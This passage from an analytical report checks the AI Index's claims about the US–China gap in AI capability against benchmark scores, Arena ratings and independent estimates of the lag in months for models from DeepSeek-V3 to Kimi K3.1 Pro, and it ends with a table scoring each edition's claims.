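| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 28.4 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU and well ahead of it in mathematics, but behind it on science and software. DeepSeek's comparison table did not include OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored higher on MMLU than any model in the table.

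V3 was much further behind on a broader measure, the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, published on yaroslavvb's personal site, matched each leading open-weight model to the earliest closed model with the same score on the index. The match for V3 was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older.

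R1 closed much of that gap. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported scores of 90.8% on MMLU, 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and 97.3% on MATH-500, and put R1 on a par with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. On *Encyclo-K* (2025), an academic test that builds its questions from separate statements of knowledge, R1 scored 49.0% and o1 46.8%. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put R1's lag behind the best closed models at 130 days on a second Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index. OpenAI had released o1-preview exactly 130 days before R1, on September 12, 2024.

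The evidence on software was weaker. DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured 25.4%. CAISI's scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', so its set-up probably explains part of the difference. On GPQA, CAISI's 72.6% was close to DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek also acknowledged that R1 was not a huge improvement on V3 in software engineering.

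The 2024 edition's claim still holds as a count after these two models, but it was out of date as a guide to quality within a year. By January 2025, a Chinese model was only about four months behind the best American releases on a broad index and level with o1 on some tests.

### Chinese and American releases after February 2025

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the largest model as stronger than R1 and "highly competitive" with o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Independent scores do not support the comparison with Gemini. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, Qwen3 scored 139.4, almost exactly the same as R1, while the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0. On *Encyclo-K*, Qwen3 scored 43.3%, below R1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.9%.

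Alibaba's reasoning version of Qwen3 came much closer that July. It scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index, about two points below xAI's Grok 4, released the same month. Chinese progress on the index then stalled. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150.0 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November, widening the gap to almost nine points. The margins of error for Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro do not overlap.

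The size of the gap also depended heavily on the task. CAISI found in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and beat GPT-5 on one set of competition math problems. But on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it solved 40.0%, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. The 2025 edition's finding of near parity therefore still held for knowledge tests at the end of that year, but did not extend to long tasks in which a model acts on a computer.

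In 2026 the Chinese releases came faster. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and in July Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis's top three were all American: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

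On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on the Progress Index, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Raschka did not compare closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had presented Qwen4-Max as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### The 2026 edition's "effectively closed" gap

Stanford HAI wrote in the performance chapter of the 2026 edition that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The section comparing the two countries uses only Arena scores. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7%. By Arena's formula, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

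That is a small advantage, but the American lead was larger when Stanford HAI called the gap closed than it had been a year earlier. This holds whether the February 2025 gap is taken as the 23 points originally reported (53% of votes) or the five points given in the 2026 edition (1,405 to 1,400, or 51%).

Much of the restatement probably comes from Arena's "style control" setting, which adjusts scores for features such as an answer's length and formatting. Stanford HAI used it for the 2026 chart. A Google model led in the 2025 edition's data for February 2025, but OpenAI's o1 led in the new series. R1's score rose by 38 points between the two editions, while the top American score rose by only 20. Such changes are to be expected if the 2025 edition used the ordinary ranking, without style control. But Stanford HAI also exported the whole series again in March 2026, and Arena may have recalculated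 old scores by then, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from style control.

A second claim in Stanford HAI's highlights, that American and Chinese models had "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025, is harder to defend. In the body of the same chapter, R1 trails o1 by five points in February 2025, although another passage has DeepSeek briefly surpassing the top American systems. According to the chart description on the web page for Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), US models "lead throughout". A Chinese model could have led for a few days between two points on the chart, but the chapter gives no score or date for such a lead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the claim in October.

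The chapter's account of open-weight models has a similar problem. Stanford HAI says the gap between closed and open models shrank to seven points by August 2024 and reopened in 2025. But R1, an open-weight model, was only five points behind in February 2025 by the chapter's own figures.

### Independent estimates of the lag

Several groups have estimated the lag in months, which is easier to interpret than a difference in points. CAISI has published some of the most detailed comparisons, but it is not neutral. It is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its tasks include helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That evaluation, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and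 hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the result as "American AI dominates", which was too sweeping, because DeepSeek-V3.1 scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro in CAISI's own tests.

To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged American models, CAISI (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, gave each model a single ability score, and looked for the date when American models reached V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro scored 800, similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance.

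In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with American models that were only two months old. The disagreement comes mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA Diamond, they scored 90% and 96%.

CAISI's work is more credible than its mandate might suggest, because it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. But the lag it measured still depends on its choice of subjects. Hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro was far behind, are two of five equally weighted domains, so the lag would be shorter for someone who mainly needs answers to science questions.

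Later Chinese models did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level at hacking with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Kimi K3 was better still at hacking, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading models. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29.

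The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British partner in that assessment, had separately estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Many other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for comparing countries. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight releases. It has 11 entries from DeepSeek-V3 onwards, and all but OpenAI's gpt-oss are Chinese.

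| Source | Models | Date of estimate | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese | Data to December 2025 | Many benchmarks | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Public and private benchmarks | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight | May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | June 2026 | Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
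| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Public and private benchmarks | About 6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 (2 when its weights came out) |

Estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone range from 2.2 to eight months, and the most likely reason is that they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the shortest estimates probably understate the lag, at least on unfamiliar tasks.

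Raschka's method has a small bias in the other direction. He counts from the day a model's weights become public, but Moonshot announced Kimi K3 up to 11 days before releasing its weights.

### The case for parity

In autumn 2026 the evidence for parity was stronger than when Stanford HAI first reported it. Bloomberg Intelligence found that American models had outperformed Chinese ones by an average of 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap was 9% in May and 6% in June. The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in October that the gap had fallen to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the paper that before DeepSeek's breakthrough China had been two or three years behind, and that it was now two or three months behind.

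Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba also had models near the top of international rankings. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks selected by Moonshot, the company's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. China led in open-weight models. Raschka estimated that the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind.

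The lower price of open models strengthens the case. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the best closed model, at 60% of the price. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A three-month lag may hardly matter to a business that needs reliable answers at low cost.

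But popularity partly reflects price, and a 3% difference in scores can understate the difference in ability. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, which fits CAISI's results. The narrowing also may not last. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's answers) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

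Near parity is therefore a fair description of results on public knowledge tests and of voters' preferences. On hard, unfamiliar tasks, the 2026 evidence better fits a Chinese lag of roughly four to eight months.

### Released and unreleased models

Like the Arena scores, nearly all of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. OpenAI had already announced o3 when R1 came out, but did not release it until April 2025. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 146.8 and R1 scored 139.3. The American lead among models that existed in February 2025 was therefore probably much larger than the lead among models the public could use. Chinese companies may also delay releasing models, but this evidence includes no comparable example.

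CAISI's tests fall partly between the two categories. In its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, it tested American models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. This method better shows what American companies can build, but ordinary customers could not get the same help with hacking from those models.

### The main claims, scored

The last column judges each claim against its usual reading, as evidence of which country was ahead in AI and by how much.

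| Edition and claim | Accurate for its date? | Held a year later? | Did the measure track the usual reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: China publishes more AI papers than the US (25% to 17%) | Yes | Yes | No: volume does not show who builds the best systems |
| 2018: US authors draw 83% more citations than the world average | Yes | The US lead did, under a new definition | Partly: it tracked the influence of research |
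| 2021: China leads in journal citations (20.7% to 19.8%) | Yes, in Microsoft's database | Yes, in another database | No: the share rises with the number of papers |
| 2021: the US had more conference papers all decade | No: China passed it in 2019 | No | No: the US lead was in citations |
| 2024: the US is the leading source of top models (61 to 15) | Yes, but the counts were incomplete | Yes, as a count (40 to 15) | No: "top" did not mean best-performing |
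| 2025: the US leads by under four points on MMLU, HumanEval and MATH | Partly: the MMLU gap probably left out o1-preview | On knowledge tests, but not on software or hacking | No: the tests were nearly saturated |
| 2025: the US leads by 1.70% on Arena | Yes, for released models | Roughly: the lead grew from 23 points to 39 | Partly: it tracked voters' preferences, not the lag |
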